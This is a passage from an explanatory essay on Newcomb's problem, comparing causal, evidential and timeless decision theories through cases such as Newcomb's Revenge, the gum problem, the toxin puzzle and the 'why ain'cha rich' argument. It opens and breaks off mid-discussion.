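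Schwarz also reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were evidential decision theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box would make the million likely, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning applied even if both boxes were transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that version, since an agent who can see the money learns nothing about it from her choice. This is only a teacher's impression of one class, but it fits the answers Yudkowsky's friends gave.

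An agent might also have had time to prepare but no warning. Should everyone commit to one-boxing now, in case they ever meet a predictor? Even under CDT, the commitment is worth $799,000 to someone certain to face a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If she thinks the chance of facing one is one in a million, the commitment is worth about 80 cents, which may still be enough to justify the effort of making a resolution.

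Schwarz objects to preparing in this way with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to find out what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put the million in the opaque box only if she concluded that you would take both. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people who have bound themselves to one-box in the original will usually find the opaque box empty.

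If the demon is also right 90% of the time, being a one-boxer costs $800,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, slightly more than it gains in Newcomb's problem. So binding yourself to one-box is worthwhile only if you think the chance of meeting the original predictor rather than the demon is above about 50.03%. Schwarz thinks nobody can say which is more likely without more information about the world. A commenter on his post replied that people judge one another's trustworthiness all the time and reward those they expect to cooperate, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about how often each occurs. But another commenter notes that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so they often have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy, and it is hard to say how much a special commitment to one-boxing would add.

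The theories disagree about what an agent should do if she first hears of the problem when the boxes are already full or empty. In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess (2004) holds that you should commit to one-boxing before the predictor has the information it will use, because you can still influence what goes into the box. Once the predictor has that information, Burgess accepts the causal answer and holds that the evidence supports two-boxing. A one-boxer who disagrees needs a premise that connects what an agent would have committed to with what she should do now.

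### Whether CDT is dynamically inconsistent

Yudkowsky offers such a premise. He calls a problem time-invariant if a given act at a given time brings the agent the same outcome whenever she decided on it. In a time-invariant problem an agent gains nothing by deciding early, so if she would pay to decide early, the fault must be hers. An agent without this fault is dynamically consistent. The charge against CDT then runs as follows:

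1. The predictor is as accurate about people who decide on the spot as about people who committed beforehand.
2. One-boxers who decide late therefore do as well as one-boxers who decide early, so Newcomb's problem is time-invariant.
3. A causal agent would nevertheless pay to decide early.
4. CDT is therefore dynamically inconsistent.

A causal theorist will reject the argument's test for when two decisions are the same, because it compares only the outcomes people receive and ignores whether their decisions cause those outcomes. Monday's resolution can cause the box to be filled, but Friday's choice comes too late to do so. Like Column, the causal agent has the same preferences throughout, so no preference has reversed.

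Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and answers it by applying the same test to EDT. An evidential agent who would pay to commit to vanilla in the soda problem could argue in her defense that choosing vanilla is bad news only after she has drunk the soda. Yudkowsky argues that if we reject her defense because the payoff from the ice cream is the same either way, we should in fairness reject the causal agent's defense too, and judge both agents by outcomes alone.

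This would be a good argument if both problems were time-invariant in the same sense, but it is doubtful that they are. "The same outcome" might refer to a comparison of groups, in which case we should look at average winnings when the predictor and the soda figures are both 90%:

| | Decided in advance | Decided on the day |
|---|---|---|
| People who take one box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| People who eat vanilla | $501,000 | $101,000 |

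By this measure Newcomb's problem is time-invariant and the soda problem isn't. Alternatively, we could ask what would have happened to one person if she had decided at the other time. Someone who drank Vanilla Soda would have drunk it whenever she settled on vanilla, so the soda problem is time-invariant by this second measure. Newcomb's problem isn't, because someone who took both boxes on Friday and got $1,000 would have got nothing if she had settled on one box that afternoon, but probably a million if she had settled on one box on Monday.

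To make both problems time-invariant, Yudkowsky has to let the prediction vary with the agent's decision while holding her soda fixed. His timeless decision theory does this, but the charge against CDT then relies on that theory and can't be used to support it. Yudkowsky more or less grants this. He writes that the argument "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", and he declines to press it until he has defended judging by outcomes.

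Each theory faces another case in which this ambiguity matters less. Meacham recounts one that Arntzenius devised against EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than the $1 she would win on the Yankees, and a losing bet loses $1 rather than $2. She can expect to be $7 down after ten games, while a causal agent who ignores the announcements and bets on the Yankees can expect to be $7 up. Before any announcement, the evidential agent would pay up to $1.40 a game to bind herself to the Yankees. A bet on the Yankees pays the same no matter when she decides on it,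 on either way of making the comparison. She also can't justify changing her plan by what she learned, since both announcements lead her to the same bet.

The corresponding case for CDT is Newcomb Insurance, from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz answers it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take one box. After choosing but before seeing inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

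| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, a causal agent trusts the predictor's record and bets that it was right. But whatever the prediction was, each plan that ends in this bet pays $50 less than another plan. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was right pays less than taking both and betting that it was wrong, and taking both boxes and betting that it was right pays less than taking one and betting that it was wrong. She can see this before she chooses any boxes. The causal theorist's earlier reply does not help here, because the predictor made its prediction before either choice, so planning early does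 not influence it.

Schwarz replies that the agent never controls both choices at once. When she picks her boxes, she has to treat her later bet much as she would another person's act, and when she bets, she has already picked her boxes. Because she can't bring about the better combination, it gives her no reason to choose differently. What a causal agent should plan depends on some details about indecision, but Schwarz accepts that on his preferred version of CDT, the best plan differs from the best individual choices, and he does not regard this as a flaw.

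The step-by-step choices he recommends, taking one box and then betting that the prediction was right, would also nearly always win $125. An agent who carried out the plan of taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would nearly always lose $25, so it isn't obvious that more control over her later self would make her better off. But someone who accepts McClennen's or Ferrero's account of planning will object that a person's later choices are not much like a stranger's, because she can settle them now by deciding.

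### What a causal agent would rewrite

Yudkowsky thinks causal theorists should at least grant a different charge, that CDT is reflectively inconsistent. A decision procedure is reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she used another. His argument for this charge requires no claim about when two decisions are the same. Suppose a causal agent expects to meet an infallible predictor. If she leaves her procedure alone, she will cause the opaque box to be empty and will get $1,000. Adding the exception "in Newcomb's problem, take only the opaque box" is better by her present standards, because it will cause the predictor to fill the box and she will get $1,000,000.

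In the gum problem, by contrast, a causal agent may well wish she had different genes, but she doesn't wish she reasoned differently. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that she herself has grounds to distinguish the gum problem from Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't show that her procedure is irrational. Yudkowsky admits that a sufficiently powerful being could make anyone want to rewrite her procedure, by threatening to harm her child unless she chose options in alphabetical order. The charge of irrationality therefore has force only if Newcomb's problem is fair in a way that this threat is not.

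The charge is also easy to overstate, because a causal agent who could rewrite herself would not become a one-boxer in general. Suppose she makes her changes on Monday. She has reason to make herself take one box from a predictor that will scan her brain on Tuesday. But if another predictor scanned it on Sunday and relied on that scan alone, her changes come too late to affect what it put in the box, and taking only one box would cost her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends that she make herself take one box if the prediction depends on what she is like after Monday's changes, and both otherwise.

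Predictors may use old and new information together, so the boundary needs a number. Let q be the chance that the box is full if she leaves herself alone, and q + r the chance if she rewrites herself to take one box. Then

- rewriting: (q + r) × $1,000,000
- leaving the procedure alone: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Rewriting is better whenever r is greater than 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, so the exception will usually apply if even a small part of the predictor's evidence dates from after the change. It does not apply when all the relevant evidence predates the change. Meacham's extreme example is a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. In that case, even a causal agent with a perfect ability to bind herself takes both boxes and ends up with $1,000.

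Yudkowsky claims only that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems", which allows a causal agent to leave some problems out. EDT is no more stable than CDT. Before the Yankees bets, an evidential agent would rewrite herself to ignore the predictor's announcements. Before a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she would rewrite herself to take one box whatever she saw, because otherwise the predictor would foresee that she would take both, and she would find only $1,000.

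### Acting as though one had committed

An agent who is too late might blame her misfortune on her inability to commit rather than on her decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory this way. Meacham states their idea as the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

In the case of Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on through infinitely many pieces in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10 units. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she accepts every piece and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself, she would be able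 to commit to stopping after the first hundred pieces.

Meacham rejects the principle. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself amounts to saying that she would have been fine in a different situation, and a decision theory should also have something useful to say about the situation she is in. We could excuse the theory if every theory led an agent like Eve to disaster, but some do not. Meacham constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. Let CS be a comprehensive strategy, a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is

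CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

where the w's are possible worlds, iu gives the agent's initial utilities, and ic gives her initial degrees of belief on the supposition that she follows the strategy. (Reading the supposition as ordinary conditional probability makes the theory evidential, and there is a causal reading too.) She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to the problem in front of her. These are the acts to which she would have bound herself at the start, had she been able to, and she needs neither willpower nor an earlier decision in order to perform them.

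Meacham says that such rules avoid the complaint that they leave their followers poor. That seems right for the evidential version, but the causal version should still recommend taking both boxes when the predictor finished before the agent's birth, for the same reason that binding doesn't help there. Meacham also grants that his rules have odd results. The evidential version recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see what is in both boxes. And if the best strategy for an alcoholic is to enjoy the atmosphere of a bar without drinking, the theory recommends going to the bar, although she expects to drink once she is there. He concludes only that the predictable disasters count against the standard theories, which may still be the best available.

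Wolfgang Spohn tries to account for the late agent within CDT by denying that she is too late to commit. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he says he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but the usual excuse, that irrationality is being rewarded, came to sound "self-pitying" to him. He begins from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink anything to get the money, and by noon you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this now, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it.

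Spohn thinks that the puzzle arises because people treat the decision and the act as one event. He separates them, so that the decision can be a common cause of the scanner's reading at midnight and the drinking at noon. If you decide tonight to drink, and deciding includes refusing to reconsider, you will drink tomorrow. Your decision brings you $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, which is a good bargain by CDT's standards.

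Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the decision causing both the prediction and the taking of one box. In the philosopher Ellery Eells's earlier version, some prior factor influences the prediction and the decision separately. The decision has no influence on the prediction, so two-boxing follows. Spohn's advice about smoking also depends on the causal structure. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises a person who has the desire to smoke to do so. If the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, he advises against both the desire and smoking. Spohn can therefore recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the standard gene case using only causal reasoning.

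All of this requires the decision to come before the prediction, but in the usual story you hear about the boxes only afterwards. Spohn answers that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along and may discover this when you deliberate, much as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. Schwarz lists Spohn among those who would have us bind ourselves in advance, but Spohn's claim is stranger because it requires no act of binding. He concedes that this claim may be the weak part of his account.

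It probably is. Your belief about polar bears follows from other things you already believed, but a settled answer about the boxes would have to follow from how you reason, and the two sides dispute how you ought to reason. He also offers no help to a person who deliberates and discovers no such commitment. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, reaches one-boxing differently, by adding non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model.

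Some one-boxers argue from determinism to a position like Spohn's. If the past fixes every choice and the predictor is perfect, then you were in effect committed to your choice before the predictor acted. But determinism would apply equally to someone deciding whether to chew gum. She would have been committed all along to chewing or to abstaining, and abstaining would still do her no good. Determinism therefore doesn't settle whether the payoff depends on what the agent was committed to.

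*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) also compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle but draws nearly the opposite lesson. It takes both problems to show that you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Burgess and Spohn can agree that it pays to have the right intention in time, but they disagree about whether the reason for having the intention is still a reason when it is time to act. Bermúdez (2010) doubts that resolute choice can settle the matter. He argues that it looks compelling to someone surveying the whole sequence of choices, but the agent who needs guidance is at one point in the sequence and doesn't have that view.

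A recent restatement of functional decision theory and its relatives treats them as theories of commitment and gives up the claim that one-boxing is the rational choice once you face the boxes. As early in life as you can, you make one very general commitment to do whatever it would have been best to be already committed to doing. From then on, you take one box because you are that sort of person. This view is attractive because nobody has to say that a choice affects the past, and a two-boxer like Schwarz might accept much of it.

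A causal agent who made the commitment today, however, would have the same reason to limit it by date, exempting predictions based on earlier evidence. Without that limit, the commitment also covers people who never made it and predictors that made their predictions long ago. It then needs support from something other than CDT, such as a theory that assesses whole policies. With or without the limit, a person who has made the commitment will keep chewing gum.

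## Payoffs that depend on choices and payoffs that depend on traits

People who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both, and people who avoid gum die of abscesses less often than people who chew it. Yudkowsky thinks the two-boxers' lower average winnings count against their reasoning, but he agrees that the chewers' higher death rate doesn't count against theirs. The averages alone can't justify treating the two cases differently.

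Take 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers again, with a predictor that is right about 90% of each group. We can sort them by what the opaque box held, just as the table of death rates sorted people by their genes:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box full | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Box empty | 100 people, nothing | 900 people, $1,000 each |

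Two-boxers do better in each row but worse overall, because most of them are in the bottom row. The chewers' death rates follow the same pattern. A causal theorist can therefore say that both averages are misleading because they compare people in different circumstances.

Yudkowsky asks why people end up in the worse row. Carriers of the gene are more prone to abscesses whatever they decide about gum. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers find an empty box because the predictor expected them to take both. It would have filled the box for anyone it expected to take only one, whatever their genes or reasons. Yudkowsky classifies problems by this difference.

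### What a payoff may depend on

Yudkowsky describes a problem by its mechanism, the series of steps that determines what each agent receives. A step may involve chance and may change something in the world that a later step uses. The important feature of a mechanism is which facts about the agent its steps use.

- In an action-determined problem, each step uses nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed.
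- In a decision-determined problem, each step uses nothing about the agent except how she chooses in decisions that she faces at some point in the problem, whether or not she has made those choices yet. Yudkowsky calls this her "decision-type".

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but the reverse isn't true. The first claim holds because any act you have performed is a choice in a decision you faced.

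Many ordinary choices are action-determined. In Yudkowsky's example, a causal agent named Randy can press one of two buttons. The brown one trips a lever that delivers $1,000, and the orange one pops a balloon that releases $10,000. Nothing happens until Randy presses a button, and anyone else who pressed it would get the same result. Payoffs from reputation are also action-determined, as long as people judge you only by what you have already done. If a predictor based its prediction only on your choices in earlier rounds, a causal agent could have good reason to take one box now, giving up $1,000 to raise the chance of getting $1 million next time.

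Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor responds at, say, 7 a.m. to a choice you make at 8. It is decision-determined, because that choice is the only fact about you that affects what goes in the box and what you take home. The predictor can make mistakes, as long as everyone who makes the same choice faces the same odds. Nozick's original version fails this condition because it penalizes coin tosses, so a person who takes one box after a toss does worse than a person who takes it after thinking. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by assuming that the predictor can foresee the toss.

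The gum problem is neither action-determined nor decision-determined, since a person's risk depends on her genes as well as on what she chews. The same is true of the Alphabetical Box, in which a superintelligence offers a mother box A, containing $1,000, and box B, containing $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses between the boxes by alphabetical order. The superintelligence monitors her thoughts, so she can't save the child by working out that she needs to take box A and taking it for that reason. In a milder version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars only if the predictor expects you to choose alphabetically. People who choose alphabetically do well, but only because the problem rewards their method regardless of what it leads them to choose.

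| Problem | What the payoff depends on about the agent | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randy's buttons | Which button he has pressed | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | Which boxes she takes, including before she takes them | No | Yes |
| Nozick's original version | Which boxes she takes, and whether she tosses a coin | No | No |
| The gum problem | Whether she chews, and whether she has the gene | No | No |
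| The Alphabetical Box | How she reaches her choice | No | No |

Newcomb's Soda is harder to classify. Yudkowsky counts it as decision-determined, which means treating the soda as a chance event in the agent's circumstances rather than a fact about her. But once she has drunk it, the soda influences her from the inside, much as a gene would. He could reply that, unlike the soda, the gene is already part of her when the problem begins. That seems a reasonable distinction, although it isn't in the definition.

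### Two vaccines

It is tempting to test for decision-determination by checking whether everyone who chose alike received the same payoff. Yudkowsky gives an example in which this goes wrong. Nearly everyone takes vaccine A and is sick for a week. A few people take vaccine B, and all of them are sick for a month. The record suggests that the outcome depends only on the choice and that A is the better one, but the full facts are these:

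| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a month |
| Second genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who has tried vaccine B had the first genotype. People who don't know this aren't being stupid when they avoid B. For people who know the table and their own genotype, taking A is sensible if they have the first genotype and foolish if they have the second, even though both groups are sick for a week.

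To tell whether a problem is decision-determined, we have to know how the payoffs come about. Even if every one-boxer in the record got the same large payoff, the predictor could have been tracking either their choices or some trait they happened to share. And the problem could still be decision-determined if some one-boxers got nothing, since that will happen with a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

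### Gloria

Yudkowsky next imagines an agent, Gloria, who knows the full mechanism of any decision-determined problem she faces. She works out each type of chooser's expected payoff, picks the type that does best, and acts as that type would. In Newcomb's problem she therefore takes only one box.

A causal agent would have committed to the same choice if warned early enough, but Gloria does not need a warning. Even if she first hears of the problem after the predictor has acted, the predictor will have foreseen that she would reason this way, so the million will very probably be there.

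Randy, watching Gloria, calls out that she is leaving $1,000 behind. She needn't believe that her choice puts money in the box, though Randy may suspect that she does. Yudkowsky points out that Gloria could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and compares the types. She can agree with Randy about what causes what and still disagree with him about how to choose.

No agent can do better than Gloria on average in a decision-determined problem that she fully understands, because an agent's expected payoff depends only on the type of choice she makes, and Gloria makes the type with the highest expected payoff. On action-determined problems, Gloria makes the same choices as a causal agent, and no agent can do better than that. So an agent can follow a single rule that has her take one box in Newcomb's problem without losing anything on problems like Randy's buttons.

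Gloria's success follows from how Yudkowsky defined her, so it does not show that her rule is rational. A causal theorist may deny that someone whose box is already full or empty should decide by comparing types of chooser. Yudkowsky accepts that he has not shown causal decision theory to be irrational, and claims only that a causal agent who expects such problems will wish she were Gloria. Gloria's rule also does not cover the gum problem, which is not decision-determined, so he needs a more general theory to cover both that problem and Newcomb's.

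Yudkowsky offers an explanation of why causal agents do worse. Suppose that pressing the orange button also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 that Randy would have received on Wednesday. If Randy leaves the deposit out of his reasoning, he will press the button for $10,000 and lose the million. Yudkowsky thinks that a causal agent in Newcomb's problem makes a similar omission, because she ignores how the kind of choice she makes affects what is in the box. This comparison will not persuade a causal theorist, because Randy's act cancels the deposit, whereas taking both boxes does not empty either of them.

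### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers put the argument from averages as a taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* that the argument begs the question if it assumes that the rational choice is the one with the highest expected return, since "expected return" here means the value that EDT assigns. He thinks the taunt is better read as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers are richer because they choose more rationally.

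Causal theorists explain one-boxers' greater winnings differently. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis adds that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose.

Yudkowsky objects that this makes the predictor sound prejudiced. A prejudiced predictor might hate the followers of some theory and leave the box empty for them, whatever they were going to choose. Their low winnings would then not count against the theory. Newcomb's predictor instead responds only to the choice it predicts, and would reward someone who took one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet. This is a good reply to the claim that the predictor punishes rational people as such. But Gibbard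 and Harper need only the weaker claim that it rewards a choice that happens to be irrational.

James Joyce makes the most careful case for two-boxing in a 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes. He replaces the boxes with a psychologist who offers people $1,000 and has already put $1 million in the bank accounts of those he expected to refuse it. Rachel takes the $1,000. Irene refuses it, has the million, and asks why Rachel isn't a millionaire too.

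Rachel answers that she is not the type of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this, so she had good reason to think her account was empty and $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, and Irene takes this as an admission that refusing was the smarter choice. Joyce denies that it is, because Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, and with them she would have taken the $1,000 as well as the million.

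Joyce is right that envying someone's situation doesn't commit you to approving of what she did in it. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel's envy is unusual because she wants only to be someone who refuses, not to have Irene's genes or upbringing, and anyone who refuses, for any reason, gets Irene's options. A chewer with the gene who envies people without it can't describe what she wants as a choice about gum. The two cases do differ in this way, though Rachel can still say that by the day of the offer, it was too late for this to help her.

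Rachel asks Irene in turn why she didn't take the extra $1,000. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, turn this question into a counter-taunt, asking why one-boxers aren't richer if they are so clever. They think such exchanges can make either side look absurd without showing that either is irrational.

Wells puts the causal case in terms of opportunity. In his Bluecomb problem, an observer fills the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box will be far richer than green-eyed people who take both, but only because of their eye color, and they would have been richer still if they had taken both. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. He argues that people with this property, like the blue-eyed people, are rich because they had a chance at a million that the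 others didn't have.

The parallel between Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem is closest for a single choice made after the scan, and weaker if we ask what would happen if people started choosing differently. If all the blue-eyed people decided to take both boxes from now on, they would get $1,001,000 each time. If everyone with the brain property decided to do the same, either they would lose the property or the scan would stop being a good predictor. Eye colour explains who gets rich in Bluecomb without any mention of choices, but the brain property explains who gets rich in Newcomb's problem only if it stays correlated with people's choices.

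Both sides agree that it is fair to compare only people who face the same choice, but they disagree about what counts as the same. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. Schwarz would hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the box, and two-boxers then always come out ahead by $1,000. The philosopher Arif Ahmed would hold fixed only what the agent knows, and then one-boxers come out ahead. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his method, and he thinks nobody else has one either.

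Lewis came to a similar conclusion by asking whether one-boxers must at least accept that a good predictor could make irrationality pay. He imagined a predictor that announces it will leave the million for people whose choice is irrational by the standards of EDT:

- If taking one box is the irrational choice, one-boxers can expect a million and two-boxers only $1,000, so EDT recommends one box after all.
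- If taking both is the irrational choice, two-boxers can expect $1,001,000 and one-boxers nothing, so EDT recommends both.
- If the choices are equally good, neither is irrational and nobody gets a million, but then taking both is better by $1,000.

Every case leads to a contradiction, so no predictor could carry out the announced policy. An evidential theorist can therefore consistently deny that people ever knowingly miss out on such a reward by being rational. Lewis, a convinced two-boxer, called the dispute a standoff.

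Yudkowsky's definitions give the one-boxer a reason to treat Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem differently, but they don't settle the dispute. The causal theorist can use the same definitions to argue that only action-determined problems are a fair test, because in those problems people are held responsible only for what they have done. Yudkowsky grants that this has "a scent of justice" about it, but replies that people constantly guess what others will do and treat them accordingly, so it is no use calling such situations unfair. Even if a theory should handle these situations, it doesn't follow that doing badly in them is irrational.

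### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz says that a one-boxer has no better claim to fairness than a two-boxer. In his Newcomb's Revenge, everyone takes both boxes, but the demon has filled the opaque one only for people it predicted would take both in the original problem. If the demon gets everyone right, people disposed to take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and those disposed to take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this case and the original are completely analogous, since each rewards a disposition.

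Yudkowsky's definition does separate them. The Revenge pays people according to what they would do in Newcomb's problem, which nobody in the Revenge faces, so it is not decision-determined. A one-boxer's poor result therefore doesn't count against her, just as the death rate among carriers doesn't count against their chewing.

Yudkowsky's reason for this clause does not depend on the demon case it excludes. With the clause, a decision-determined problem uses no more information about an agent than an action-determined one. Both use only the choices she makes in the problem, and they differ only in when they use them.

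We can also check whether the definition is rigged in favour of one-boxing by putting both problems into one. Suppose everyone is certain to face Newcomb's problem and then the Revenge, and the demon responds to the choice made in that first problem. The combined problem is decision-determined, because everyone now faces the decision that the demon cares about. With 90% accuracy throughout, and both boxes taken in the Revenge, the expected payoffs are:

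| Choice in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | The Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $901,000 | $1,002,000 |

Gloria takes both boxes in each. She has no attachment to one-boxing, and she takes the Revenge into account once it is part of what she faces.

Suppose a driver leaves someone stranded in the desert because he foresees that she would not pay him once she was safe. She never faces the decision whether to pay, so on a strict reading of the clause the case is not decision-determined. Yet Yudkowsky wants to include it, at least when the driver is an ideal predictor. We could loosen the clause to cover any decision that could arise in the problem. That would include the desert case and still exclude the Revenge, in which Newcomb's problem never arises. But the payoff would then depend on choices that some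 agents never make, and Yudkowsky could no longer say that it depends on no extra information about those agents.

The clause excludes the Revenge for a reason, but that reason will not persuade a causal theorist. To her, what you would choose in this problem and what you would choose in another are both facts about you that the predictor used before you acted. She can grant that the two facts differ but deny that the difference affects what you should do now. The clause also doesn't settle Schwarz's practical question of whether to become a one-boxer, because unfair demons matter to that question as much as fair ones.

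### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that average payoffs don't vindicate evidential decision theory, even if they seem to favour it, because its success doesn't generalise. With transparent boxes and an accurate predictor, evidential agents usually end up with $1,000, just as causal agents do.

Gibbard and Harper had used a version of this case against the taunt. In their story, a million people open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Ten thousand find a million dollars, and all but a hundred of them then leave the $1,000 behind. If wealth showed who was rational, refusing money in plain view would be rational, which Gibbard and Harper thought absurd. Greene and Yudkowsky both accept that refusing it is rational. Yudkowsky replies that this seems absurd only by the standards of the theories under test,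 and that nobody could ever change theories if they judged each new one by whether it agreed with their present one.

Wells tries to show that evidential agents can do worse even when everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying changes nothing inside. A predictor, which we can suppose is perfect, has already predicted whether you will pay. It has also set a light:

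- on, if the box holds the cheque and it expects you to take the box for free
- off, if the box holds the bill and it expects you to pay
- on or off by another coin toss in the remaining cases.

You may look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking. An evidential agent who looks will reason as follows:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | Gain $3,000 | Gain $2,667 on average |
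| Light off | Lose $3,667 on average | Lose $4,000 |

She would therefore pay whatever she saw, and lose $2,000 on average. Knowing this, she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses only $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average. Gloria does the same, because the light doesn't affect anyone's payoff and the problem is action-determined.

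A reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any one problem in which evidential agents do worse. It derives four problems from his example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well in each. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) raises a similar objection to the Yankees bets from the previous section, arguing that the example is subtly incoherent. The transparent boxes are enough for Greene's purpose, though, because nobody disputes what EDT recommends there.

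Greene thinks the two sides disagree because they are running different experiments. If we vary the act and hold fixed whatever the act can't influence, including the contents of the box, taking both boxes does better. If we vary the theory an agent uses, and start early enough for the predictor to respond to it, theories that recommend taking one box do better. He also requires that payoffs not depend directly on which theory an agent uses, much as Yudkowsky excludes the Alphabetical Box. He gives the example of a flu treatment, which isn't ineffective just because someone poisons all the patients who take it.

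In Solomon-like problems, both experiments favour the same choice. Greene's example is the smoking problem with a lesion in place of the gene. Neither the smoker's act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from anything. Both experiments also favour chewing gum, for the same reason. Someone who thinks we should test theories rather than acts can therefore defend both taking one box and chewing the gum in causal terms.

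Greene's test does not always give the same answer as Gloria's comparison. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says that we would then be testing whatever produced the agent rather than how well the agent reasons. Gloria doesn't consider when the prediction was made, so she would still take one box if such an early predictor tracked people's choices and nothing else about them.

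## Agents who already know their own inclinations

In the gum problem, EDT recommended abstaining because most chewers carry the gene. That calculation assumes the agent knows nothing about herself except whether she will chew. Defenders of EDT reply that she knows more, and that EDT recommends chewing once she uses what she knows. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defense because it assumes that a person with the gene feels a "tickle", such as a craving for gum, before she chooses.

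### Noticing the craving

Suppose that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers crave gum, and that people chew it if and only if they crave it. Since half the population carries the gene, 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers are carriers, the same shares we have been using.

An agent who notices the craving should put her chance of having the gene at 90% before she decides anything. If chewing would tell her nothing more, the chance stays at 90% whichever act she considers, and the death rates in the gum table then give her these risks:

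| | Chance of the gene | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the craving | 90% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| She has no craving | 10% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

EDT recommends chewing in both rows. It seemed to recommend abstaining only because we compared the 80.9% risk of someone who craves gum and chews it with the 19.8% risk of someone who does neither, and no one person is choosing between those risks.

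The craving screens off the gene from the act. With G for having the gene, C for chewing and D for the craving, P(G | C & D) = P(G | D), and the same holds for abstaining. The figure of 90% doesn't matter. If g is the agent's chance of having the gene, given what she knows about herself, her risk of death is

- if she chews: 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) = 0.08 + 0.81g
- if she abstains: 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) = 0.11 + 0.88g

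Abstaining is riskier by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between 3 and 10 percentage points for every value of g. When g is 50%, the risk is 55% if she abstains and 48.5% if she doesn't, the same figures that CDT compares. The agent still conditions on her act, as EDT requires, but doing so no longer changes g.

### Traits the agent cannot notice

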